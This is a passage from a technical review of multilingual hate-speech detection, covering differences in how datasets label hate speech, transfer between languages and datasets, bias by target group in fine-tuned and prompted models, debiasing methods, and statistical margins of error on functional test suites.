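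A test on held-out COLD posts would help decide between these explanations. A model should do badly on them if it has forgotten Mandarin and well if it has learned COLD's rule. Fine-tuning the same models on the Mandarin posts alone would show whether the other seven languages contributed. If Gemma still fell to about 65, interference from those languages could not be the cause.

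## Differences in what datasets label as hate speech

The Mandarin losses in the Southeast Asian experiment may have come from COLD's labelling rule rather than from Mandarin itself. The same doubt applies to most comparisons between languages. Each language's labelled posts usually come from a separate project, with its own definition of hate speech, platform, search terms and time period. Models also lose accuracy when the dataset changes within a single language, so part of a gap between two languages may come from differences between their datasets.

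### A different project for each language

The training data behind SEAHateCheck shows how much these projects can differ. The shares below are for the full datasets, before Ng and colleagues sampled from them.

| Language | Source of the posts | Targets covered | Approximate share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Zhihu and Weibo | groups and individuals | 50% |
| Tagalog | tweets about Philippine elections | race, sex, disability, religion, class and others | 47% |
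| Tamil | YouTube comments collected for sentiment analysis | no clear target groups | 25% |
| Indonesian | Twitter | religion, race, disability, gender, other slander | 14% |
| Vietnamese | Facebook and YouTube | any group or individual | 11% |

Deng and colleagues, who built COLD, say they use "offensive language", "toxic language" and "hate speech" interchangeably. Of the 2,107 offensive comments in COLD's more finely labelled test set, 288 attack individuals and another 617 attack groups in discussions of regional prejudice. HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes most insults to individuals and does not list regional origin within a country as a protected characteristic. Up to 43% of the test set's offensive comments could therefore be non-hateful by HateCheck's standard.

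COLD's training labels are also partly automatic. Deng and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 hand-labelled comments, used it to label more, and sorted the results into bins by score. They checked about a tenth of each bin by hand. If about 90% of the checked labels were correct, they accepted the bin. Otherwise, annotators relabelled all of it. They did this for six rounds, and some of the classifier's mistakes probably remain in the training data.

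The Tamil dataset labels comments as positive or negative, so a negative label may only mean that a viewer disliked a film. The Tagalog dataset consists of election tweets, which presumably contain a lot of abuse of candidates and their supporters, who are not protected groups under HateCheck's definition. Datasets that match this definition poorly can still be useful, since all nine models improved on the Tamil tests after fine-tuning.

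Some of the dataset definitions listed in the 14-language study differ greatly, although Bokaei and colleagues describe most of the definitions as broadly consistent. The Bengali definition covers dehumanising one or more people, whether or not they belong to a protected group. The Persian, Spanish and German definitions, unlike HateCheck's, include attacks on people for their political views. The collection periods also differ, with Arabic tweets from 2016 to 2018 and Persian ones from 2020 to 2022.

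Loosely labelled posts, like the Malay complaint about car drivers, can also raise a transfer score. Bokaei and colleagues' examples of the Urdu model's successes include a Bengali post that accuses a group of hackers of lewdness and a Hindi post that mocks politicians for putting the building of temples and mosques ahead of helping people.

Definitions of hate speech vary widely even in English. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. All 20 mention a target, but only some mention implicit hate or the consequences of hate speech. Melis and colleagues then prompted three language models with different combinations of these elements. The definition affected the scores, but not in the same way for every model. More detailed definitions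 reduced missed hate speech in some cases and false alarms in others.

### Changing the dataset within English

Edman and colleagues measured how much a change of dataset lowers scores within the same language. They tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of its 36 English training datasets. They also trained nine other models, each without the training data from one of those nine datasets. The average score was 70.3 when training included data from the test dataset, 56.4 when it didn't, and 50.4 without fine-tuning. About 70% of the gain from fine-tuning therefore depended on examples from the same dataset.

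That average overstates the loss for ordinary hate speech detection. Six of the 17 tasks, such as sorting sexist posts into fine categories, have no full equivalent in the other datasets, and the loss on these averaged 27 points. The loss on the other eleven averaged 6.6 points. The five yes-or-no tasks below are the closest to ordinary hate speech detection.

| Dataset and question | No fine-tuning | Own training part left out | All training data |
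|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18: misogynous? | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS: sexist? | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC19: hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19: hateful towards women or immigrants? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval20: offensive? | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

Here, leaving a dataset's own training split out of fine-tuning lowered the score by 5 points on average. In two of the five cases, fine-tuning on the other datasets gave a lower score than no fine-tuning. On HatEval19, the fine-tuned model scored below the untuned one even when HatEval19's training split was included, so the training and test splits of a single dataset can also differ.

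HatEval19 and HASOC19 define "targeted" differently. Under HatEval19's guidelines, a hateful post is targeted only if it attacks an individual, while HASOC19 also counts attacks on groups. About half of HatEval19's training examples are targeted, compared with 85% of HASOC19's. When Edman and colleagues left out HatEval19's own examples, the score on the pair of HatEval19 tasks that includes this label fell from 80.0 to 29.3, one of the largest losses. The difference in definitions explains only part of the fall, because the other task in the pair also had no close equivalent in other datasets.

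The models in this test still had at least 35 other English datasets to learn from. Developers who have only one dataset can expect larger losses. *XHATE-999* (Glavaš, Karan and Vulić, 2020) found this with three English datasets, which cover personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, aggression on Facebook and Twitter, and hateful comments on Fox News stories. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, an English-language model.

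| Training data | Examples | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on social media | Tested on Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 71,754 | 87.8 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Social media | 10,341 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| Fox News | 919 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| All three | 83,014 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 59.8 |

Training on a different dataset lowered scores by 5 to 33 points. The Fox News collection is tiny, which partly explains its poor results on other datasets. Size cannot explain the Wikipedia results, because that collection is seven times as large as the social media one, yet training on it instead lowered the score on social media posts by 27 points. For comparison, training on English instead of German lowered the score on German posts by 21 points in the 14-language study. This comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but changing the dataset alone can evidently produce a loss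 of that size.

### The same content judged in different countries

A shared definition would not remove all of these differences, because people apply the same definition differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 980 posts from an existing, largely American collection and 600 from Reddit and YouTube, chosen to reflect Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States judged every post, and the majority view within each country became its label.

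Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) extended the approach to several languages in *Multi3Hate*. They had the captions of 300 English memes translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and two native speakers checked each translation. At least five people in each of five countries then judged the memes in their own language. Both teams gave annotators the United Nations' definition of hate speech.

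| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |
| Two random panels of mixed nationality | about 81% | 79% |

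The last row shows that two panels of five people disagree on about a fifth of the items even when their members come from a random mix of countries. Grouping the annotators by country adds only about two percentage points of disagreement for the posts and five for the memes, so most of the disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people. The true effect of country could be larger, because the mixed panels also contain cultural differences, and two panels from the same country might agree more often than two mixed panels do.

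Recruitment may also have contributed to the differences between countries' labels in CREHate. Lee and colleagues used a different recruitment platform for Singapore than for the other countries, and Singapore's labels differ the most. But some of the disagreements look cultural. For example, a post with a slur for Aboriginal Australians counted as hateful in Australia, Britain and South Africa, but not in Singapore or the United States.

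Translation errors explain little of the disagreement over memes. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators in the two countries had labelled some memes differently. Language errors accounted for 5.2% of the reasons, and ambiguity or careless annotation for another 10.3%. The rest concerned social norms, sensitivity about minorities, history and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. For example, only the German panel judged a meme joking about arriving in time for New Year in Cologne to be hateful. Hundreds of complaints of sexual offences in the city on New Year's Eve in 2015 had set off a dispute over refugees.

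These disagreements limit how well any transferred model can score. The American panel labelled 51% of the memes hateful and the Indian panel 60%, and they agreed on 67%. It follows that both panels labelled about 39% of the memes hateful and about 28% non-hateful. A model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would then have these results against the Indian ones:

hateful recall = 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65

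non-hateful accuracy = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

J = 0.65 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.35

The model would get a mediocre score in Hindi even if it understood every word. This is an extreme case, since Bui and colleagues chose memes on sensitive topics and these two countries agreed least. Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested an actual model, GPT-4. Its accuracy on the same English posts was 80.6% against the American labels and 74.7% against the Singaporean ones.

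### Contradictory lessons in one model

When developers pool datasets, such differences become contradictions in the training data. Suppose an English dataset and a Mandarin one both contain the insult "Shut up, you idiot", aimed at one person. The English annotators labelled it non-hateful because it attacks no protected group, but the Mandarin annotators labelled it hateful because their project counts all offensive posts as hate speech.

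If the model represents the English and Mandarin versions of the insult identically, it must give them the same probability p of being hate speech. Each English example lowers the model's score in proportion to p, and each Mandarin example raises it in proportion to 1 − p. With equal numbers of examples, these effects cancel at p = 0.5, and the model has learned nothing about the insult. With three English examples for every Mandarin one, they cancel at p = 0.25, and the model misclassifies every Mandarin example.

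Real models can usually tell languages apart, so they can also account for labelling differences by language. In the simplified formula s = w·m + w·l + b, the model can learn a lower offset, w·l, for English than for Mandarin. The table uses offsets of −1 for English and +1 for Mandarin, sets b to 0, and assumes that Tamil, which has no labelled examples, happens to get the same offset as Mandarin. A positive score means "hateful".

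| Sentence | Meaning term | English | Mandarin | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a protected group | +3 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
| Insult to one person | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harmless remark | −3 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The model now fits both training sets perfectly. On a Tamil test that uses HateCheck's definition, it would get every personal insult wrong, and a researcher might conclude that transfer to Tamil had partly failed. The same model would score perfectly on a Tamil test that uses the Mandarin project's labels. The model ranks the three sentences identically in every language, and the tests differ only in their rule for personal insults.

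Pooling datasets with different rules does not always hurt performance. Edman and colleagues found that HIPPO beat models trained on single datasets in 14 of 17 tasks. Each of its training questions names the category, such as "hateful" or "offensive", which helps the model tell the rules apart. Category names do not help when two projects use the same word differently, as with "targeted". Adding each project's definition to the prompt might help, but Edman and colleagues warn that a model could learn to use a fixed definition only to identify the dataset, so they suggest paraphrasing it.

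Among the three English collections, adding the Wikipedia and social media examples to the Fox News ones lowered RoBERTa's score on Fox News comments from 70.3 to 59.8 but raised BERT's from 48.9 to 54.3. The test set contains only 99 comments, so neither change is reliable.

### Gaps that remain when the content is the same

Scores can differ between languages even when a test uses the same definition of hate speech throughout. SEAHateCheck uses one definition and the same 655 templates in all its languages, yet one version of Qwen scored 77 in Vietnamese and 58 in Tamil. This was before any fine-tuning, so mismatched hate speech training sets cannot explain the gap. Differences between the tests might still explain part of it, because translators adapted the sentences, and the slurs, protected groups and shares of hateful cases vary by language.

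*XHATE-999* controls the content more tightly. Glavaš and colleagues took 999 test items from their three English collections and had native speakers translate them into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. The translators could change the wording to preserve how abusive an item was, and each item kept its English label. A model fine-tuned on English Wikipedia comments was therefore tested on the same comments, labelled by the same rule, in every language.

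XLM-R's best score on the Wikipedia items was 89.2 in English, but it still averaged 73.9 in the other five languages after extra pretraining on text with abusive words in each language. Transfer was more stable on the social media and Fox News items, provided that the English training data came from the same collection. In 90% of cases where a model labelled an English item correctly but its translation incorrectly, it had missed abuse in the translation. The missed abuse typically involved idioms such as "bird brain", deliberate misspellings and words with a second, abusive meaning.

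Changing the language lowers performance by about 15 points on the Wikipedia items, a loss that differences between datasets cannot explain. Within English, changing the dataset lowered performance by 5 to 33 points in the same study. These figures don't establish the relative size of the two effects for ordinary posts. Glavaš and colleagues excluded items that depended on very local knowledge, which are likely to be among the hardest to transfer, and the English labels don't account for cultural disagreement about what counts as hate speech.

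Separating the two causes for ordinary posts would require two projects that each collect posts in the same two languages, say English and Malay. Each project would apply its own definition and search method to both languages, with equal numbers of posts and equal shares of hateful ones. Researchers would train a model on one project's English posts and test it on all four collections:

dataset effect = score on the same project's English posts − score on the other project's English posts

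language effect = score on the same project's Malay posts after training on them − score on those posts after training on English

Testing on the fourth collection, the other project's Malay posts, would show whether changing the language and the definition together lowers performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Bilingual annotators should also label a sample from every collection to check that each project applied its definition the same way in both languages.

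An easier version could start from existing data. Bilingual annotators could relabel a few hundred test posts in each of the 14 languages under HateCheck's definition, and researchers could rescore the models' existing predictions. If the gap between the English-trained and German-trained models on German posts shrank from 21 points to five, most of the original gap would have come from the German dataset's labels. If it stayed near 21, those labels would not be the main cause, but differences in topic and platform could be.

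## Bias by language and by targeted group after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned classifier can do well on average and still do much worse in some languages, or for some groups, than in others. Three kinds of bias matter here:

- Language bias: the model labels text hateful too readily or too rarely in a particular language.
- Missed hate: the model catches a smaller share of the attacks on one group than of equivalent attacks on other groups.
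- False alarms on harmless mentions: the model flags more neutral or friendly sentences about one group than about other groups.

In the simplified formula for the score, language bias is an error in the language offset, w·l. A similar term can represent the effect of a group's name:

s = w·m + w·l + w·g + b

Here g is the part of the sentence vector that comes from the group's name, and m is the rest of the meaning. Suppose w·g is +1 for Muslims and −1 for seniors, and the other terms add up to +0.5 for a mild attack and −0.5 for a friendly remark. The model then flags both sentences about Muslims, which score 1.5 and 0.5, and neither sentence about seniors, which score −0.5 and −1.5. The error in the group term causes the model to flag the friendly remark about Muslims and miss the attack on seniors.

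### Swapping the group name

Real posts about different groups also differ in topic, wording and strength, so a gap in error rates between groups can have many causes. HateCheck's templates remove most of these causes by changing only the group's name from one version of a sentence to the next, so any difference in the model's labels must come from the name.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, turn this comparison into a number. For each template, they take the error for one group (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right) and subtract the average error for the other groups:

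excess error for a group = average over templates of (error for that group − average error for the other groups)

If a model tested on seven groups misses "I hate GROUP" only when the group is women, this template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to the sum for each of the other six groups. The average over hateful templates measures missed hate, and the average over harmless templates measures false alarms.

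The method assumes that a sentence is equally hateful whichever group it names. It does not work for slurs, because one group's slur may be harsher than another's. It also cannot measure bias by language, because translation changes the whole sentence.

### Hindi false alarms and Spanish slurs

XTC, the model fine-tuned on Italian, Portuguese and Spanish tweets, shows how large bias by language can be. Röttger and colleagues report that it correctly labelled 81.4% of positive statements about protected groups in Italian but only 40.0% in Hindi, where it flagged the other 60% as hateful.

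High recall can be misleading in such a language. The table compares how often XTC flagged attacks that use a slur with how often it flagged positive statements about groups. The last column subtracts the second rate from the first to give J for these two tests alone.

| Language | Slur attacks flagged | Positive statements flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 71% | 24% | 46 |
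| Portuguese (training language) | 77% | 33% | 44 |
| Italian (training language) | 52% | 19% | 34 |
| French | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| German | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| Polish | 51% | 26% | 25 |
| Arabic | 77% | 52% | 25 |
| Spanish (training language) | 43% | about 29% | 15 |
| Dutch | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| Hindi | 64% | 60% | 4 |

XTC caught more slur attacks in Hindi than in Italian, but it flagged positive statements in Hindi almost as often as slurs. Moving the Hindi threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, and would not necessarily help the model distinguish slurs from positive statements.

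XTC had a different problem in Spanish, where it caught only 43.3% of slur attacks even though Spanish was a training language. It caught about 90% of Spanish threats, so a general tendency to label Spanish text as not hateful cannot explain the missed slurs. The suite uses Argentinian Spanish, and some of its slurs may have been rare in the training tweets. Spanish speakers also use some slurs as ordinary swear words, so the model may have learned to ignore them.

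The Polish results fit the idea of a language offset better. XTC missed more Polish than Italian cases in most hateful categories, but it correctly labelled 91% of Polish insults to individuals as non-hateful, compared with 60% in Italian and 42% in Hindi. Röttger and colleagues conclude that a multilingual model may need separate calibration for each language.

The models in SGHateCheck erred mostly by missing hate speech, with recall close to zero in Tamil, but their errors on harmless sentences also varied by language. In Ng and colleagues' results for each test, Llama 2 fine-tuned on English, Malay and Mandarin flagged 31% of positive statements about groups as hateful in Malay and under 2% in Mandarin. It also caught fewer hateful cases in Malay than in Mandarin, so a lower threshold for flagging Malay sentences cannot fully explain the gap.

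Bias can even vary within a language. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tested Hindi sentences in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English. One version of mBERT caught 69% of the hateful cases in ordinary Hindi but 14% of those in romanised or mixed text. Recall for Perspective, the commercial tool, fell from 70% to 30%. XTC flagged too much romanised Hindi as hateful, so the direction of the error depends on the model as well as the script.

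### Scores by targeted group

Röttger and colleagues also compared XTC's results for seven groups in three languages, using sentences that differ only in the group they name. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Group | French | Mandarin | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.9 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Immigrants | 66.8 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
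| Black people | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Gay people | 56.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is 14.5 points in French and about 8 points in Italian and Mandarin. French and Mandarin were both new languages for XTC, but the worst-served group was gay people in French and Black people in Mandarin. Developers therefore cannot rely on a check in one language to find the worst-served group in another.

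In all three languages, the model's two highest scores are for women and immigrants, who are also the main targets in the Spanish training tweets. This suggests that the model's strengths and weaknesses carried over from the training data to new languages, although three languages are too few to prove it. Macro-F1 combines missed hate with false alarms, so the table does not show which kind of error caused a low score.

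In SGHateCheck, Ng and colleagues averaged F1 over five models and four languages after fine-tuning on English, Malay and Mandarin. Seniors had the lowest average of the 14 groups, at 0.389, and Muslims the highest, at 0.532. The average understates the gap, because SEA-LION barely worked as a classifier and scored about 0.25 for both groups. The gap was much larger for Mistral, the best model:

| Group | Average of five models | Mistral |
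|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.532 | 0.720 |
| Chinese people | 0.514 | 0.699 |
| Women | 0.509 | 0.648 |
| Immigrants | 0.469 | 0.658 |
| Hindus | 0.457 | 0.608 |
| Buddhists | 0.441 | 0.544 |
| People with mental illness | 0.432 | 0.578 |
| Seniors | 0.389 | 0.462 |

This comparison is less controlled than one that changes only the group's name in otherwise identical sentences. The team tested only a checked sample of its cases, so the sentences about seniors may not match those about Muslims. The scores also include Tamil, where most of the models missed nearly all hate against every group.

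Both sets of scores describe bias after fine-tuning. They cannot show whether fine-tuning reduced it, because there are no comparable scores from before.

### Before and after fine-tuning in Southeast Asia

SEAHateCheck does provide a comparison by protected category, but a weak one. Ng and colleagues give these F1 scores for the silver cases, which a language model wrote:

| Category | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
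|---|---|---|
| Religion and ethnicity | 0.70 to 0.78 | above 0.80 in most cases |
| Disability | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| People living with HIV | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Disability and HIV each gained 13 points, but religion and ethnicity improved too. Disability trailed religion and ethnicity by 15 to 23 points before fine-tuning and by at least 12 points afterwards, so the gap may have shrunk by several points or hardly at all.

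These numbers warrant caution. In the paper's results for whole languages, Vietnamese was the only language in which most fine-tuned models scored above 80 on the silver cases, which is hard to reconcile with scores above 0.80 for religion and ethnicity in most cases. The same discussion attributes a gain for Gemini to fine-tuning, but Gemini is a closed model that the team did not fine-tune. The categories also cover different countries. Only the Philippine and Vietnamese lists include people living with HIV, and the Indonesian list leaves out disability, so a gap between categories may partly be a gap between languages. The training data also covered the test languages, so the scores don't measure bias in a new language.

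Fine-tuning on labelled Tagalog posts reduced false alarms in Tagalog for most models. On the manually checked gold cases, eight of the open models flagged an average of 39% of positive statements about groups as hateful before fine-tuning and about 26% afterwards. SeaLLM improved most, from 75% to 19%, but SEA-LION got worse, from 11% to 19%. These figures combine all the groups, so the gap in false alarms between groups could still have grown.

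### An identity-swap audit of four models

Models can have such biases without hate speech fine-tuning. In September 2026, Wang and Song prompted four recent language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) to classify the English HateCheck cases. All four did well overall, with a J between 0.91 and 0.93.

For the audit, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. The table gives each group's excess error in percentage points, where a positive number means more errors for that group than for the other six. It also gives the 95% interval, which reflects how much the estimate could vary with a different sample of templates.

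| Model | Group | Excess missed hate | Excess false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | Women | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| Hy4 | Immigrants | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek | Women | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek | Immigrants | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GLM | Women | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.3) |
| GLM | Immigrants | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 2.6) |
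| GLM | Black people | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.1) | +3.6 (0.2 to 7.8) |
| MiniMax | Women | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | +1.4 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| MiniMax | Immigrants | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | +2.6 (0.0 to 6.1) |

Hy4's 8.3-point difference means it misses about 27 more attacks out of 325 when the target is women than when it is an average other group. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare how common different kinds of hate are would undercount hate against women. The small estimates are less reliable, because four models, seven groups and two kinds of error give 56 comparisons, and a few intervals could exclude zero by chance. The results for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek are probably too far from zero to be due to chance.

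The models also output a short reason for each label. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful and described it as personal dislike of an individual. It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful and described it as aversion to a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the attack on women but caught it for other groups, and in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek. These reasons may not reflect how a model arrived at its label, but the stated criteria differ consistently between women and other groups.

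Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. The excess clearly remained in both models, and it is uncertain whether the definition reduced it, because the intervals for both changes include zero (−3.7 to +0.5 points for Hy4 and −4.1 to +0.5 for DeepSeek).

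The definition made Hy4 worse for immigrants, raising its excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points (interval for the increase, 1.8 to 6.1). The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason for labelling attacks on immigrants non-hateful.

Many of the apparent differences in false alarms between groups came from the test suite. GLM flagged 10.4% of all harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on cases with slurs that members of the group use for themselves, and the suite contains such cases only for some groups. On matched templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points. That is still above zero, but with only 96 harmless templates, the interval is too wide to show whether the remaining bias is trivial or serious.

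The audit covers only English, and only models from Chinese developers. Running it in a new language on the same model, before and after fine-tuning on other languages, would show whether transfer narrows or widens the gaps between groups.

### Why bias survives fine-tuning

Training data covers some groups far better than others. Ng and colleagues list the targets covered by HateXplain, one of the English collections behind SGHateCheck, including Muslims, Jews, women, refugees and several ethnic groups. Their list omits older and disabled people, and includes only Islam among SGHateCheck's four religions. The other English collection labels racism and sexism. This coverage matches the results, in which Muslims score highest while seniors, people with mental illness and Buddhists score near the bottom. The match does not prove that coverage explains the scores, because the Malay collection's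 definition does include age and disability.

Group names can also become cues for hate. Suppose that 80% of the training posts that mention Muslims are hateful and that only 20% of those that mention seniors are. A classifier that knew nothing but the name would fit the data best with these scores:

Muslims: ln(0.8 / 0.2) = +1.4

seniors: ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.4

Fine-tuning can build part of this difference into the group term, w·g. If the model represents "Muslims" and its Hindi translation similarly, this bias will carry over to Hindi along with anything it has learned that helps it detect hate speech.

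Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, measured how group names affect model scores in English. They put seven group names into 333 HateCheck templates and subtracted each template's median score from each group's score. All five models they tested scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims higher, and sentences about women and disabled people lower. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points for Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, which its developers had trained to reduce bias from identity terms and dialect.

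Local groups may be missing from both the training data and the tests. Das and colleagues chose ten targets for their Hindi suite, including Dalits, lower castes, Bangladeshis and Pakistanis. The English suite has seven, and only women, Muslims and gay people appear in both. Swapping group names from even a well-translated English list therefore wouldn't measure bias against Dalits.

One apparent piece of evidence about local groups is an artefact of the measure. Ng and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.799 on neutral mentions of groups in the English suite and 0.598 in Singlish, which they see as a sign of the challenges of a local context. Because all the sentences in this test are harmless, a model with no errors scores 1, but a single false alarm makes the F1 for the hateful class 0 and lowers macro-F1 to about 0.5. In Singlish, one model made no errors and the other four correctly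 labelled at least 98% of the sentences, which is enough to produce an average of 0.598. The 20-point gap may therefore come from a handful of sentences.

### Attempts to remove the bias

The simplest correction subtracts a group's average shift from the model's score. If a name swap shows that mentioning Muslims raises scores by 0.13, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.52. Jin and colleagues measured the shifts on the HateCheck templates and tested the correction on more varied English sentences written by GPT-3.5. These are the results for Perspective:

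| Group | Hateful recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| Disabled people | 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Gay people | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.97 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.89 |

The correction made recall more equal and raised average F1 for the hateful class from 0.84 to 0.88, but it also increased missed hate against gay and Black people. It had little effect on ToxDect-roberta or on Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, because their scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, where a small shift rarely changes the label.

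This method needs templates instead of labelled posts, which makes it attractive for a new language. But it needs the right shift for that language, and the groups on which XTC performed worst differed between French, Italian and Mandarin. A correction measured in English could therefore increase bias in another language.

Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, tried to transfer the correction itself between languages. Their method, IMSAE, removes information about an attribute from the sentence vectors before classification. For an attribute with two values, it finds the direction u, a vector of length 1, that is most strongly associated with the attribute, and subtracts the part of each sentence vector x that lies along it:

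x′ = x − (u·x)u

IMSAE repeats this step with different combinations of languages, because removing a direction that fits their average may leave traces in each language. The test language can be left out, in the hope that the other languages contain the directions that matter for it.

Shao and colleagues tested the method with mBERT on hateful tweets in English, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese. Their measure was the gap in hateful recall between tweets by two groups of authors, such as men and women. Without any data from the test language, the gap narrowed in 11 of 18 cases and widened in seven, and the average fell from 7.0 to 4.6 points. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

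| Test language | Attribute of the author | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Race | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| English | Age | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | Age | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Portuguese | Race | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Portuguese | Age | 17.6 | 21.0 |

Data from the test language lowered the average gap further, to 3.8 points, but the Portuguese gap by race rose from 1.0 to 12.3. The Portuguese training set had about 800 tweets and the test set was even smaller, so some of these changes may be noise. A gap close to zero is also ambiguous, because a classifier that catches no hate from either group of authors has no gap. Accuracy barely changed, but it would not reveal such a failure where hateful tweets are rare.

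These results also concern who wrote a post rather than whom it attacks. Applying IMSAE to targeted groups would be riskier, because only attacks on protected groups count as hate speech, so a classifier needs information about which group a sentence is about. Erasing that information could remove a bias against one group but also leave the model unable to recognise hate speech.

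## How to read a small gain on a functional test suite

Many of the reported gains for new languages are only a few points. In SGHateCheck, for example, adding Malay and Mandarin posts to the English training data raised average accuracy in Tamil from about 32% to 35%. A gain this small can come from better detection, but also from the choice of test cases, randomness in training or a model that labels more cases "hateful" regardless of content. Even a real gain on a test suite may help little on a platform where nearly all posts are harmless.

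### Near-copies and the margin of error

A test suite is a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test cases as a random draw from a much larger set of possible cases, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on all of them. If a model is right on a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. Annotators checked 2,851 Tamil cases for SGHateCheck. At p = 0.5, where the margin is widest, that gives 1.8 points either way.

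The test cases are not independent. They come from 399 templates, about seven each, and cases from one template usually differ only in the group they name. A model that misses "I hate Muslims" will probably miss "I hate Hindus" too. A gain of three points is about 86 Tamil cases, which could result from the model changing its label for every group in just 12 templates.

The effect of these near-copies depends on the correlation ρ between a model's errors within a template. It is 0 if an error on one case is no guide to the others, and 1 if the model always gets a template's cases all right or all wrong. With m cases per template, n cases are worth only

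n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, the Tamil cases are worth 2,851 / (1 + 6.15 × 0.7), or about 540, and the margin grows to 4.2 points. Other values of ρ give these results:

| Correlation within templates | Equivalent independent cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,851 | 1.8 points |
| 0.33 | about 940 | 3.2 points |
| 0.55 | about 650 | 3.8 points |
| 0.7 | about 540 | 4.2 points |
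| 1 | 399 | 4.9 points |

The value of 0.7 is an assumption. Wang and Song paired HateCheck cases with misspelled versions of the same sentences and found that errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.55 for Hy4 and 0.33 for MiniMax. Those pairs differ in spelling, while cases from the same template differ in the group named, so the correlation within templates could be higher or lower.

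The number of templates is uncertain too. Ng and colleagues report 399 templates for Tamil, but the translated and handwritten templates in the same table add up to 481, which would make the margin 3.9 points. Leaving out the 375 Tamil cases they dropped hardly changes the margin, as long as the remaining cases still cover all the templates.

Researchers who have a model's answer to every case do not need to assume a correlation. Miller gives a formula that takes it from the data:

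clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases from the same template. A pair increases the sum if both answers are right or both are wrong, and reduces it if only one is right.

Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. The factor in the Tamil example is 2.3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 2.5.

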